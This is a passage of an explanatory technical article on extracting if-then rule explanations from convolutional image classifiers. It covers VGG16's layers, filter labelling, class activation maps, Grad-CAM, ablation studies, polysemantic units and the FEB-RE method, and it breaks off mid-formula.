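# Rule-based explanations of image classifiers from high-level convolutional features

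## How a convolutional network classifies an image, and what a rule explanation is

A convolutional neural network assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom" or "forest". It computes the class using millions of numerical weights, and people can't tell why it chose that class just by reading them. A rule-based explanation is a list of if-then statements that matches the network's answers as closely as possible. For example, a rule might say that if a bed is present and a tree trunk is absent, the class is "bedroom". Beds and tree trunks are high-level features, which are patterns that the network's last layers detect, often objects or parts of objects.

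In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) date the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Most methods since then suit networks with few layers, but image classifiers have many, and their inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own. Following one photograph through an image classifier shows which parts of the network could be used in a rule.

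### From pixels to class scores

VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, is a common test case in this research. It has 13 convolutional layers, 3 fully connected layers and about 138 million weights. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the network starts from 150,528 numbers.

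The first layer applies 64 filters to these numbers. A filter is one learned pattern detector; papers also use the words kernel and channel. Every filter in VGG16 covers a patch three positions wide and three high, and has one weight for each number in the patch. The network multiplies the numbers by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this at every position in the image. For filter k at row i and column j, the result is

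aₖ(i, j) = max(0, bₖ + Σ wₖ(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c))

where x is the input, wₖ the filter's weights and bₖ its constant. The sum runs over the offsets u and v, each of which takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and over c, the colour values of a pixel.

In a grey-scale image, a filter with three identical rows (−1, 0, 1) and a constant of zero detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Over a patch with brightness 0 in its left and middle columns and 1 in its right column, the total is 3. Over an evenly lit patch, it is 0. Over a patch with brightness 1 in its left column and 0 elsewhere, it is −3, which is then set to 0.

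For each image, a filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. The filters of the second layer take the first layer's 64 feature maps as input instead of the three colour values, and each later layer likewise takes the feature maps of the layer before it.

VGG16 also shrinks the maps at five points by max-pooling, which divides each map into two-by-two blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. The maps go from 224 positions on a side to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of filters per layer rises from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer, called conv5_3, has 512 filters, and each produces a map of 14 by 14 numbers.

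After the final pooling, 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers remain. They feed into a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of all 25,088. This layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights. The next layer also has 4,096 units, and the last has one per class (1,000 in the original version). The last layer outputs the class scores, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the highest number is the network's answer.

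### Why late filters respond to objects

Each output of a first-layer filter depends on nine pixels, enough to detect an edge or a patch of colour. The outputs of later filters depend on larger areas. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked layers of three-by-three filters cover an area of five by five, and three layers cover seven by seven. Pooling widens the area much faster. One number in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 depends on 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of the photograph.

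Each filter combines patterns detected by the layer before it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces such combinations through the weights of InceptionV1, another image classifier. In that network, filters for large curves have positive weights on smaller curve detectors arranged along the line of the curve, and negative weights on detectors for the opposite orientation. A car detector in a later layer has positive weights on wheel detectors at the bottom of its window and on detectors for car windows at the top.

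Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for such object detectors in a VGG16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each filter, they marked the image positions where its activation was in its top 1 percent, and they used a second model, which outlines things in images, to mark where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared. They then labelled each filter with the concept that overlapped best, measuring overlap as the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either. When overlaps below 4 percent were left out, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. The filters two layers earlier matched only 28 classes of object but 25 parts.

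The network's training images were labeled with scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway", rather than objects such as airplanes, yet one filter became an airplane detector. On a separate collection of photographs, a threshold on that filter's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy (averaged over the two groups). However, the filter's overlap with the outlines of airplanes was only 9.0 percent, so "airplane" only loosely describes the pattern it detects, though it is the best name available.

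Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network's answers depend on these filters. They set the output of the four most important filters for the class "ski resort", which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, to zero. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. When they kept only the 20 most important filters and turned off the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 percent. A small share of the filters carries most of the evidence for a class, which makes short rules more plausible.

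Some filters, however, have more than one meaning. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A rule with the condition "cat face is on" would mislead its reader whenever a car activated the unit.

### Rules and global explanations

A rule here is a statement of the form "if these features are on and those are off, the class is X". Each "feature is on" or "feature is off" is a condition. El Mekkaoui and colleagues write the general form in logical notation as

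IF (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₅) THEN o₁

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". With x₁ for a bed, x₂ for a tree trunk, x₅ for a lamp and o₁ for the class "bedroom", it reads: if bed and lamp are on and tree trunk is off, the class is "bedroom". Feature maps contain graded numbers, so a method must first turn each filter's activation into on or off by comparing it with a threshold, a step known as binarisation.

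A rule set is a collection of such rules that together classify images. It needs a method, such as a default class, for images that satisfy no rule, and another, such as an order or a vote, for images that satisfy rules with different classes.

A rule set of this sort is a global explanation, which describes how the model classifies images in general. A local explanation covers a single decision. Heat maps such as class activation maps are local because they mark the regions of one image that raised a class score. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) places semi-local explanations between the two. These describe what the images of one class have in common. Of the 81 distinct rule extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 are global. A global rule set can also explain a single decision, because the rule that applied to an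 image is a reason for the model's answer.

### Three ways to extract rules

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted rule-extraction methods into three kinds by how much they use the network's internal workings. Researchers still use this division, for example in *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compact networks for small devices.

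Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the pairs. An early example, TREPAN, builds a decision tree by querying the trained network. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve rule sets until their outputs match those of a network for tabular medical data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Such methods work on any model, but their rules only relate inputs to outputs and don't describe what happens in between.

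Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combine them. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) starts at the output of a fully connected network and works back layer by layer. Trieu and Son tested it on two synthetic datasets and left convolutional networks to future work. Decompositional methods are computationally demanding because a unit with n on-or-off inputs has up to 2ⁿ input combinations to search, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Researchers therefore limit the number of conditions per rule, search only combinations that occur in the data, or simplify the network first by pruning, which removes weights, units or filters.

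Eclectic methods combine the two, examining the network's units but producing rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. Validity interval analysis, for example, takes a candidate rule that restricts the inputs to certain ranges and propagates those ranges through the layers to check whether the rule is consistent with the network.

### Why the conditions are features and not pixels

Any of these approaches could in principle produce rules over the pixels of a photograph, but the rules would be useless to a reader. A condition such as "the red value at row 112, column 80 is above 0.4" doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, and if the bed in the picture moves ten pixels to the left, some conditions that described the bed will describe the wall instead. There would also be 2 to the power of 150,528 possible images, even if each of the 150,528 input numbers could only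 be on or off.

Moving to the last convolutional layer does not solve the problem if each position in each feature map counts separately, because 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions give 100,352 candidate conditions. *ERIC*, in which Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi present a system for extracting rules from convolutional networks, discusses an earlier method by Bologna and Fossati that used single neurons of that layer as conditions. Because the method was complex, Bologna and Fossati classified images only with the rules for the fully connected part, and used a second set of rules, which reached down to the pixels, only for explanation.

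The remedy is to treat all the positions of a filter as one feature. The method reduces each feature map to a single number, then converts that number to on or off, which leaves 512 candidates. A condition then means "this pattern occurs somewhere in the image", and if the filter matches a recognisable object, a person can label it with a word. The rules no longer include where the bed is or how strongly its filter responded.

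### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Because a rule set discards information, it will classify some images differently from the network. Accuracy is the share of images that the rules, or the network, classify correctly. Fidelity is the share of images for which the rules give the same class as the network, whether or not that class is correct. A third measure, rule-set size, is the total number of conditions in all the rules.

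Suppose a network sorts photographs into bedrooms and forests, and a method has extracted three rules from it:

- if bed is on, the class is "bedroom";
- if bed is off and tree trunk is on, the class is "forest";
- if bed is off and tree trunk is off, the class is "bedroom".

Ten invented test images give these results:

| Image | Correct class | Bed | Tree trunk | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
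| 1 | bedroom | on | off | bedroom | bedroom |
| 2 | bedroom | on | off | bedroom | bedroom |
| 3 | bedroom | on | off | bedroom | forest |
| 4 | bedroom | off | on | forest | forest |
| 5 | bedroom | off | on | forest | bedroom |
| 6 | forest | off | on | forest | forest |
| 7 | forest | off | on | forest | forest |
| 8 | forest | off | on | forest | forest |
| 9 | forest | off | off | bedroom | forest |
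| 10 | forest | off | on | forest | bedroom |

The network classifies seven of the ten images correctly (all but 3, 4 and 10), so its accuracy is 70 percent. The rules also classify seven correctly (all but 4, 5 and 9), but they agree with the network on only six (1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8), so their fidelity is 60 percent.

Image 3 might be a bedroom with leafy wallpaper. The bed filter is on and the rules give the correct class, but the network, which also uses hundreds of other filters, gives "forest". This raises the rules' accuracy and lowers their fidelity. The result is useful to someone who wants a good classifier, but it doesn't explain why the network fails on wallpaper, because the rules do not reproduce the failure. In image 4, the reverse case, the bed might be out of view and a thick wooden post might activate the tree-trunk filter. The rules and the network are both wrong, which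 lowers the rules' accuracy and raises their fidelity, and the rules may have identified the cause of the mistake. Townsend and colleagues show three real photographs on which their rules and the network made the same error.

Papers do not always distinguish fidelity from accuracy. Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing the accuracy of the rules with the accuracy of the network. By that definition, the rules in the ten-image example would match the network perfectly because both are 70 percent accurate, even though they disagree on four images. In the best configuration on Trieu and Son's first dataset, which has two classes, the network reached 96.3 percent accuracy and the rules 94 percent. With those accuracies, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 percent of the cases.

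Rules extracted from a network can be more accurate than the network itself. Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks on typical patient records and tested them on records with extreme values. The extracted rules were more accurate on the extreme records in seven of nine comparisons. The network did better on breast cancer and diabetes with 95 percent of the data for training. On heart disease, with the middle 80 percent of the data for training, the rules reached 82.9 percent accuracy and the network 77.7 percent. They suggest that small rule sets capture general patterns without the noise that a network also fits.

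Size is independent of both measures. The three rules above have five conditions, while "If bed is off and tree trunk is on, the class is 'forest'; otherwise 'bedroom'" has two and gives the same answer for every image. Townsend and colleagues count conditions on the grounds that longer rule sets take longer to read, but they note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure explainability. The count is a rough measure of readability because it gives the same weight to a condition about a bed and a condition about a filter nobody can name.

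Shortening a rule set usually reduces its fidelity, but the loss can be small. When Kodavanti and colleagues added a second goal to the evolution, keeping the number of conditions low, the average rule set for heart disease, with the same 80 percent split, shrank from 132 conditions to 7, and its accuracy on typical records fell from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. Those conditions refer to the named columns of a medical table, but the filters of an image classifier have no names until someone finds out what they respond to.

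## Activation maps as evidence for a class

To name a filter, a person has to see what activates it. An activation map is any picture that shows which image regions or pixels are associated with a feature's activation or a class score. A map for a single filter can justify calling that filter "bed" in a rule. But the rule "if bed is on, the class is 'bedroom'" also implies that the bed filter raises the network's score for "bedroom". Evidence for that comes from the weights between the filter and the class, or from an experiment that switches the filter off.

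### Pictures of what a filter responds to

The easiest pictures to get are photographs from the network's training or test set. Researchers run them through the network, record the highest activation in the filter's feature map for each one, and keep the photographs with the highest values. Bau and colleagues show the top five for each filter. If all five contain a bed, "bed" is the natural label. But the top images are extreme cases. In a rule, a filter counts as on whenever its activation exceeds a threshold, which may happen on thousands of images that look nothing like the top five.

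Five photographs of bedrooms that activate the same filter may also share pillows, lamps and carpets, so the shared scene alone does not show what the filter responds to. Researchers enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and use it as a mask to see which part of the photograph activates the filter. In VGG16, each number in the 14 by 14 map covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and interpolation smooths the steps between squares. Bau and colleagues highlight only the region where the enlarged map exceeds the filter's top-1-percent threshold. For one filter, that region covered the heads of all the people in the picture.

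Each number in the map depends on far more than 256 pixels, so these masks show roughly where the filter was active but not which pixels made it active. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, argue that enlarged maps from late layers make the network seem to use a larger region than it does. They instead trace the activation back through the layers to individual pixels. They also average the 100 image patches that activate a filter most. For a network that classifies cats, the averages include the dark head of a Siamese cat and the nose and mouth of a cougar. A unit in a fully connected layer has no grid of positions to enlarge, and FEB-RE, a method for small fully connected networks, uses correlation maps instead.

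Researchers can also generate an image that activates the filter. They start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the filter's activation, adjust all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeat. Penalties keep the image from turning into high-contrast static. A synthetic image can separate the filter's pattern from things that merely appear beside it in photographs, such as pillows. But the result looks unlike any photograph or anything in the network's training data.

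### The class activation map

None of these pictures involves a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that in one type of network the link from filter to class is simple enough to calculate exactly. In such a network, global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer: it replaces each feature map with the average of its numbers. A single linear layer then computes the class scores from these averages. For one class, with n positions in each map,

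Fₖ = (1/n) Σ aₖ(i, j)

S = Σ vₖ · Fₖ

where aₖ(i, j) is the activation of filter k at row i and column j, Fₖ is its average, vₖ is the weight of filter k for the class, and S is the class score before softmax. Zhou and colleagues set the constant in the last layer to zero because it made almost no difference.

The score is a sum with one term per filter, so each filter's contribution is its average times its weight. With three filters and the class "bedroom", the calculation might be:

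| Filter | Average activation | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| tree trunk | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| desk | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Score | | | 2.7 |

The bed filter contributes more than the total score, and the other two filters reduce it slightly. If the tree-trunk filter had an average of 2.0 instead of 0.1, its contribution would be −2.0 and the score would fall to 0.8. In a rule, this kind of evidence appears as the condition "tree trunk is off".

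To get a picture, Zhou and colleagues swapped the order of the two sums. Instead of averaging each map and then weighting the averages, one can weight the maps, add them up position by position, and average at the end:

M(i, j) = Σ vₖ · aₖ(i, j)

S = (1/n) Σ M(i, j)

M is the class activation map. Suppose each feature map has only four positions. The bed filter's map has 8 in the top left, the desk filter's has 2 in the top right, and the tree-trunk filter's has 0.4 in the bottom left, with zeros everywhere else. These maps have the averages in the table. The class activation map is 12 in the top left, −0.8 in the top right, −0.4 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right. Its average is 2.7, which is the class score. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map marks the top left corner as the evidence for "bedroom".

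The contributions are exact for the score of one class, but the network's answer depends on how that score compares with the scores of the other classes. If the bed filter's weight for "hotel room" is 1.4, the filter adds 3.0 to the score for "bedroom" and 2.8 to the score for "hotel room". This is strong evidence that the photograph shows one of the two, but it favours "bedroom" over "hotel room" by only 0.2.

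Zhou and colleagues also ranked the filters by their weights for each class. In a scene classifier, the top filters for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detected blackboards, chairs and tables. In an object classifier, filters for dog faces and body fur ranked highest for "lakeland terrier". Zhou and colleagues compared the network to a bag of words, where each filter is a word that helps identify a class. The if-then rules for image classifiers rely on a similar view of filters. But ranking filters by weight alone can mislead, because a filter with a large weight contributes nothing to images in which it is inactive.

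Averaging is one of several ways to reduce a feature map to a single number. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their GoogLeNet network that took the maximum of each map instead. It classified images about as well, with an error of 35.6 percent against 35.0 percent for averaging, but its error in locating objects was slightly higher (57.8 against 56.4 percent). They explain that an average rises when the filter is active over the whole object, while a maximum depends only on the strongest activation.

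### Networks with more layers after the filters

VGG16 lacks this simple structure because three fully connected layers follow its convolutional part. Each unit in the first of these layers has 49 weights for each filter, one for each position in the pooled map, and the first two layers replace negative totals with zero. The effect of the bed filter on the score for "bedroom" therefore depends on where the bed is and which other filters are active, so no single number in the network is the weight of "bed" for "bedroom".

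Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by rebuilding the network. They removed every layer after conv5_3, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result on 1.3 million images. The error on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9 percent. The maps also explain the rebuilt network rather than the original, and the two may use different evidence.

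Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, left the network as it was and estimated the missing weights from gradients. For each position in each feature map, they calculated how much the class score would change per unit of change in the activation. The average of these gradients over a filter's map serves as its weight:

αₖ = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ · aₖ(i, j))

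L is the Grad-CAM map. The maximum removes negative values, so the map marks only regions that support the class. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, every gradient for filter k equals vₖ/n, so Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the class activation map, divided by a constant.

In VGG16 the weights are approximations, and they can be inaccurate in two ways. If a bed in the lower half of the picture raises the score for "bedroom" and a bed in the upper half lowers it, the gradients partly cancel when averaged. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a class score is 1 − max(0, 1 − a), where a is a filter's activation. At a = 2, the gradient is 0, which makes the filter seem irrelevant, although switching it off would lower the score from 1 to 0.

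To check their maps, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM maps, 0.208 with class activation maps, and 0.168 with guided backpropagation, which traces a score back to the pixels. Perfect agreement would be 1, so even the Grad-CAM correlation is low, and a map may miss much of what a score depends on.

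The maps can still show that a network relies on the wrong thing. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90 percent. Researchers can similarly use class activation maps to compare a network before and after pruning.

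Because Grad-CAM removes negative values, it cannot show evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, this version's map for "cat" would mark the dog. Conditions of the form "feature is off" need this kind of evidence.

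### Presence, association and dependence

Someone who reads "if lamp is on, the class is 'bedroom'" could take it to mean any of three things:

- Presence: the lamp filter is active in this photograph.
- Association: the lamp filter is active more often, or more strongly, in bedrooms than in other scenes.
- Dependence: the network would be less likely to answer "bedroom" if the lamp filter were off.

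A feature map is enough to show that a feature is present in an image. Showing that the feature is associated with a class requires activations from many images of different classes, and showing that the classifier's output depends on it requires an intervention. Wan and colleagues similarly separate explanation methods that find statistical or functional relationships from methods that change something inside the model and observe the result. They consider the second kind more direct evidence of causal influence.

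A filter's activation can be associated with a class even when the network's score for that class does not depend on it. For example, a filter for blue sky may be active in nearly every photograph of a ski resort but have zero weight for "ski resort". A rule with the condition "sky is on" could still have high fidelity, because blue sky and the network's answer occur together in the data, but it would fail on a photograph of a ski resort taken in fog.

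In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, a filter's contribution to a class score also measures how much the score depends on that filter. Switching off the bed filter in the worked example lowers the score by 3.0, from 2.7 to −0.3. VGG16 lacks this structure, so researchers have to switch a filter off and measure how the score changes.

### Filters that are often active for a class

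*Network Analysis for Explanation* (Kuwajima and Tanaka, 2017) uses an early method that relies on association to explain the decisions of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. CaffeNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, each producing a map of 13 by 13 positions. Kuwajima and Tanaka took the maximum of each map, adjusted it for the filter's average so that the filters were comparable, and used a threshold to classify the filter as on or off. They did this for 100 training images per class and stored the filters that were most often on in a table. The explanation for a new image is the set of filters that are on and appear in the table for the class the network chose.

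People then wrote descriptions for the filters, and the system listed up to three of these descriptions. Some later systems, such as NeSyFOLD, label filters automatically. The network misclassified a photograph of a bird on a tiled roof as a snake, and the explanation included "squiggle", which fits the edges between the tiles. Kuwajima and Tanaka judged the explanations by reading them. They did not switch any filters off, so their lists show which features were present and associated with the class, but not whether those features caused the classification.

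A filter that is frequent in one class may be frequent in every class. In Kuwajima and Tanaka's illustration with five filters and three classes, the first and fifth filters are on the lists of frequent filters for dog, cat and bird, so only the other three distinguish the classes. The lists also come from the 100 images per class that the network classified most confidently, so they describe typical examples better than difficult ones.

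Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, look for combinations of filters, and only in regions that matter to the decision. The method has four steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each image and cut out the patches with the highest values. Black out the patches one at a time and stop when a further patch changes the class score by less than 0.1.
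2. For each patch, record the filters with the highest total activation inside it (the top 5, 10 or 25) together with the class that the network predicted.
3. Find the sets of filters that occur together in at least half of a class's records.
4. Turn these sets into rules of the form "filters 92, 274 and 288 → Siberian husky", and keep the ten best for each class.

Rules are ranked by support multiplied by confidence. Support is the share of all records that contain both the filters and the class, and confidence is the share of records with those filters that have the class. If filters 92, 274 and 288 occur together in 60 records for huskies, 60 for poodles and none for other classes, the rule for "Siberian husky" has a confidence of 50 percent. These filters indicate a dog, but other filters are needed to determine the breed. In ResNet50, a deeper network than VGG16, Meynen and colleagues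 found a pair of filters shared by four breeds, including the husky and the Alaskan malamute. They use the rules to find important filters and do not test them as a classifier, so the rules' fidelity has not been measured.

### Switching filters off

Ablation directly tests whether a network's accuracy on a class depends on a particular filter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, used an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set one filter's weights and bias to zero, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured accuracy on 200 validation images per class. Removing a filter that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Overall accuracy can barely reflect such losses, because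 a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

This resolved a disagreement. An earlier ablation experiment had found that filters which respond mainly to one class are no more important to overall accuracy than others, and had suggested that studying them could be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding for overall accuracy. They measured the selectivity of a filter for a class as

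(m − m′) / (m + m′)

where m is the filter's mean activation on images of the class and m′ its mean on all other images. A filter with a mean of 3 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5. The more selective a filter was for some class, the more its removal damaged the accuracy of the class it affected most. In the last convolutional layer, removing a single filter cost at least one class more than 10 points for over half of the filters, and the largest loss was 50 points, for "waterfall". Association with a class therefore predicts dependence fairly well, although it does not prove it in any one case.

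Groups of filters matter more than single ones. Zhou and colleagues removed filters one after another, each time choosing the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

Bau and colleagues repeated their ski-resort experiment for all 365 classes, using the training images to rank the filters and separate images to measure the effect of removing them. When they removed the 20 most important filters for a class, accuracy at telling that class from other scenes fell to 53.0 percent on average, almost the level of guessing. When they kept only those 20, accuracy fell by just 3.6 points.

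The filters most important for recognizing one class contribute little to recognizing the others. Removing the 20 most important filters for "ski resort" barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes (53.3 to 52.6 percent), but keeping only those 20 reduced it to 2.1 percent. A rule set for many classes therefore needs many different filters. Bau and colleagues also found that filters important to many classes tend to match a nameable concept better than filters important to only one class or none. A rule that separates two similar classes may therefore need a filter without a good name.

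Oramas and colleagues select filters by regression before they test them. For each image, they reduce each filter's map to one number, then find a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the class. A limit on the total size of the weights forces most of them to zero, and the filters with nonzero weights count as relevant. The method selected between 28 and 248 features, depending on the dataset and the layers included. On all four datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet, setting the selected features to zero reduced accuracy more than removing random features did. The reduction was larger when the selection included the fully connected layers, so rules over convolutional filters leave out some of the information the network uses.

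Meynen and colleagues compared their own filters with those from Oramas's method, which they restricted to the last convolutional layer. For each ImageNet class, they set the selected filters to zero and measured accuracy on that class. The table gives the averages over all 1,000 classes.

| Filters switched off | Filters per class, VGG16 | Accuracy, VGG16 | Filters per class, ResNet50 | Accuracy, ResNet50 |
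|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.59% | 0 | 76.13% |
| Random | 10.00 | 71.39% | 10.00 | 76.08% |
| Oramas and colleagues | 5.40 | 50.53% | 5.44 | 69.74% |
| Meynen and colleagues, top 5 | 6.79 | 55.17% | 6.79 | 71.11% |
| Meynen and colleagues, top 10 | 10.20 | 45.67% | 10.20 | 68.63% |
| Meynen and colleagues, top 25 | 8.80 | 53.91% | 8.80 | 71.26% |

Both methods find filters that matter far more than random ones. The top-10 version of Meynen's method lowers accuracy the most in both networks, but it also switches off almost twice as many filters as Oramas's. With 5.4 filters per class, Oramas's method lowers accuracy more than Meynen's does with 6.79 or 8.80. The effects are much smaller in ResNet50, perhaps because its last layer has four times as many filters, so ten are a smaller share.

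Ablation can understate a feature's importance. Several filters in Bau's network match "airplane", and if one is turned off, the others may be enough for the network to recognise a runway. Ablation can also overstate a feature's importance, because setting a filter's activation to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurs with real photographs, and the later layers may handle it badly. Removing random filters has a tiny effect, which suggests that overstatement is not a large problem when only a few filters are off.

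### Filters with more than one meaning

An ablation experiment measures the effect of removing a whole filter, including its responses to things its label doesn't mention. If the "bed" filter also responds to sofas with blankets, some of the accuracy lost on "youth hostel" may come from sofas. The labels that Kuwajima and Tanaka collected suggest that such mixtures are common in CaffeNet. Their explanation of a photograph of an ambulance lists one filter as "rubber tires or heads of birds" and another as "faces of black dogs or black square windows". Readers will pick the alternative that fits the picture. A label with more alternatives is more likely to include one that fits, even when the filter had little effect on the decision.

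A concept can also be spread over several filters. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, by Xie and colleagues (2017), matches objects in scenes with small groups of late feature maps instead of single ones. The network's decisions tended to be correct when it strongly recognized objects typical of a few scenes, while objects common to many scenes could mislead it.

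The pictures can also mislead. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation produces nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" when a photograph contains both. In a test, 43 people identified the class being explained in 44 percent of cases with guided backpropagation alone, and in 61 percent when it was combined with Grad-CAM.

A more basic weakness of synthetic images is that they may not show what a unit detects in photographs. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues modified networks so that a unit's synthetic image showed an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the unit's behaviour on photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. A synthetic image of a bed is therefore weak evidence that the filter detects beds in photographs, unless the photographs that activate the filter most also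 show beds.

The ablation results fit the filters' labels. When Zhou and colleagues removed the filter whose top images showed waterfalls, performance fell most on the classes "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring". When they removed a wheel filter, it fell most on objects with wheels. If the labels were badly wrong, the affected classes would have looked unrelated to them. This supports the labels of the filters that Zhou and colleagues show, but a filter can match its label in the classes it affects most and still respond to other things elsewhere.

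Nick Cammarata helped describe the unit for cat faces and car fronts in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay on image and language models that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread such units. They were usually explained by superposition, in which a network with too few units stores unrelated patterns in the same one. Cammarata instead blames problems in the design of InceptionV1 and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture.

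Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay's wider argument little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The result for image models concerns an improved version of InceptionV1, so it is encouraging for new networks but doesn't show that the filters of VGG16 or CaffeNet have single meanings.

A second finding, from November 2026, concerns what each neuron adds to a language model's output rather than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs at different times. For example, one adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for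 the author of a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap did not test image classifiers, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also study language models, so neither paper is evidence about convolutional filters.

Even if Cammarata is right about images, the label in a rule may still be wrong. *Media Monitor* reports that he now thinks the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. The condition "V shape is on" would describe the unit correctly, but the reader would learn less from it than from "cat face is on" about why the network classified the image as "cat".

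## Visualised features, merged units and if-then rules in small networks: FEB-RE

A rule can show each feature as a picture instead of naming it. Eun-Hun Lee and Hyeoncheol Kim (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretation of the Deep Neural Network*, build such rules with FEB-RE, short for feature-based rule explanation. The method draws a picture of every late-layer feature, merges features that repeat one another, and writes if-then rules over those that remain. FEB-RE works only on fully connected networks, which have no filters or feature maps. Lee and Kim left convolutional networks to future work.

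Lee and Kim tested FEB-RE on MNIST (handwritten digits), notMNIST (letters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), three collections of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images with ten classes each. The networks have 784 inputs (one per pixel), four hidden layers of 400, 200, 100 and 50 units, and ten outputs. Lee and Kim also trained smaller networks, with hidden layers of 200, 100, 50 and 16 units, on four classes from each collection, such as the digits 0, 1, 5 and 8. They treat each unit of the last hidden layer as one high-level feature, so a network has 50 or 16 features before merging.

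### Pushing units towards on or off

In most of the hidden layers, as in VGG16, a unit replaces a negative total with zero and has no upper limit. In the feature layer, Lee and Kim require the sigmoid function

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the unit's weighted sum plus its constant, and h is its activation, which always lies between 0 and 1. An activation of 0.98 clearly means "on" and 0.02 clearly means "off", but 0.5 means neither. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that decompositional methods assume that activations are discrete after training, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Lee and Kim therefore add a penalty to the error that the network minimises during training:

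new error = classification error + c · Σ min(1 − h, h)

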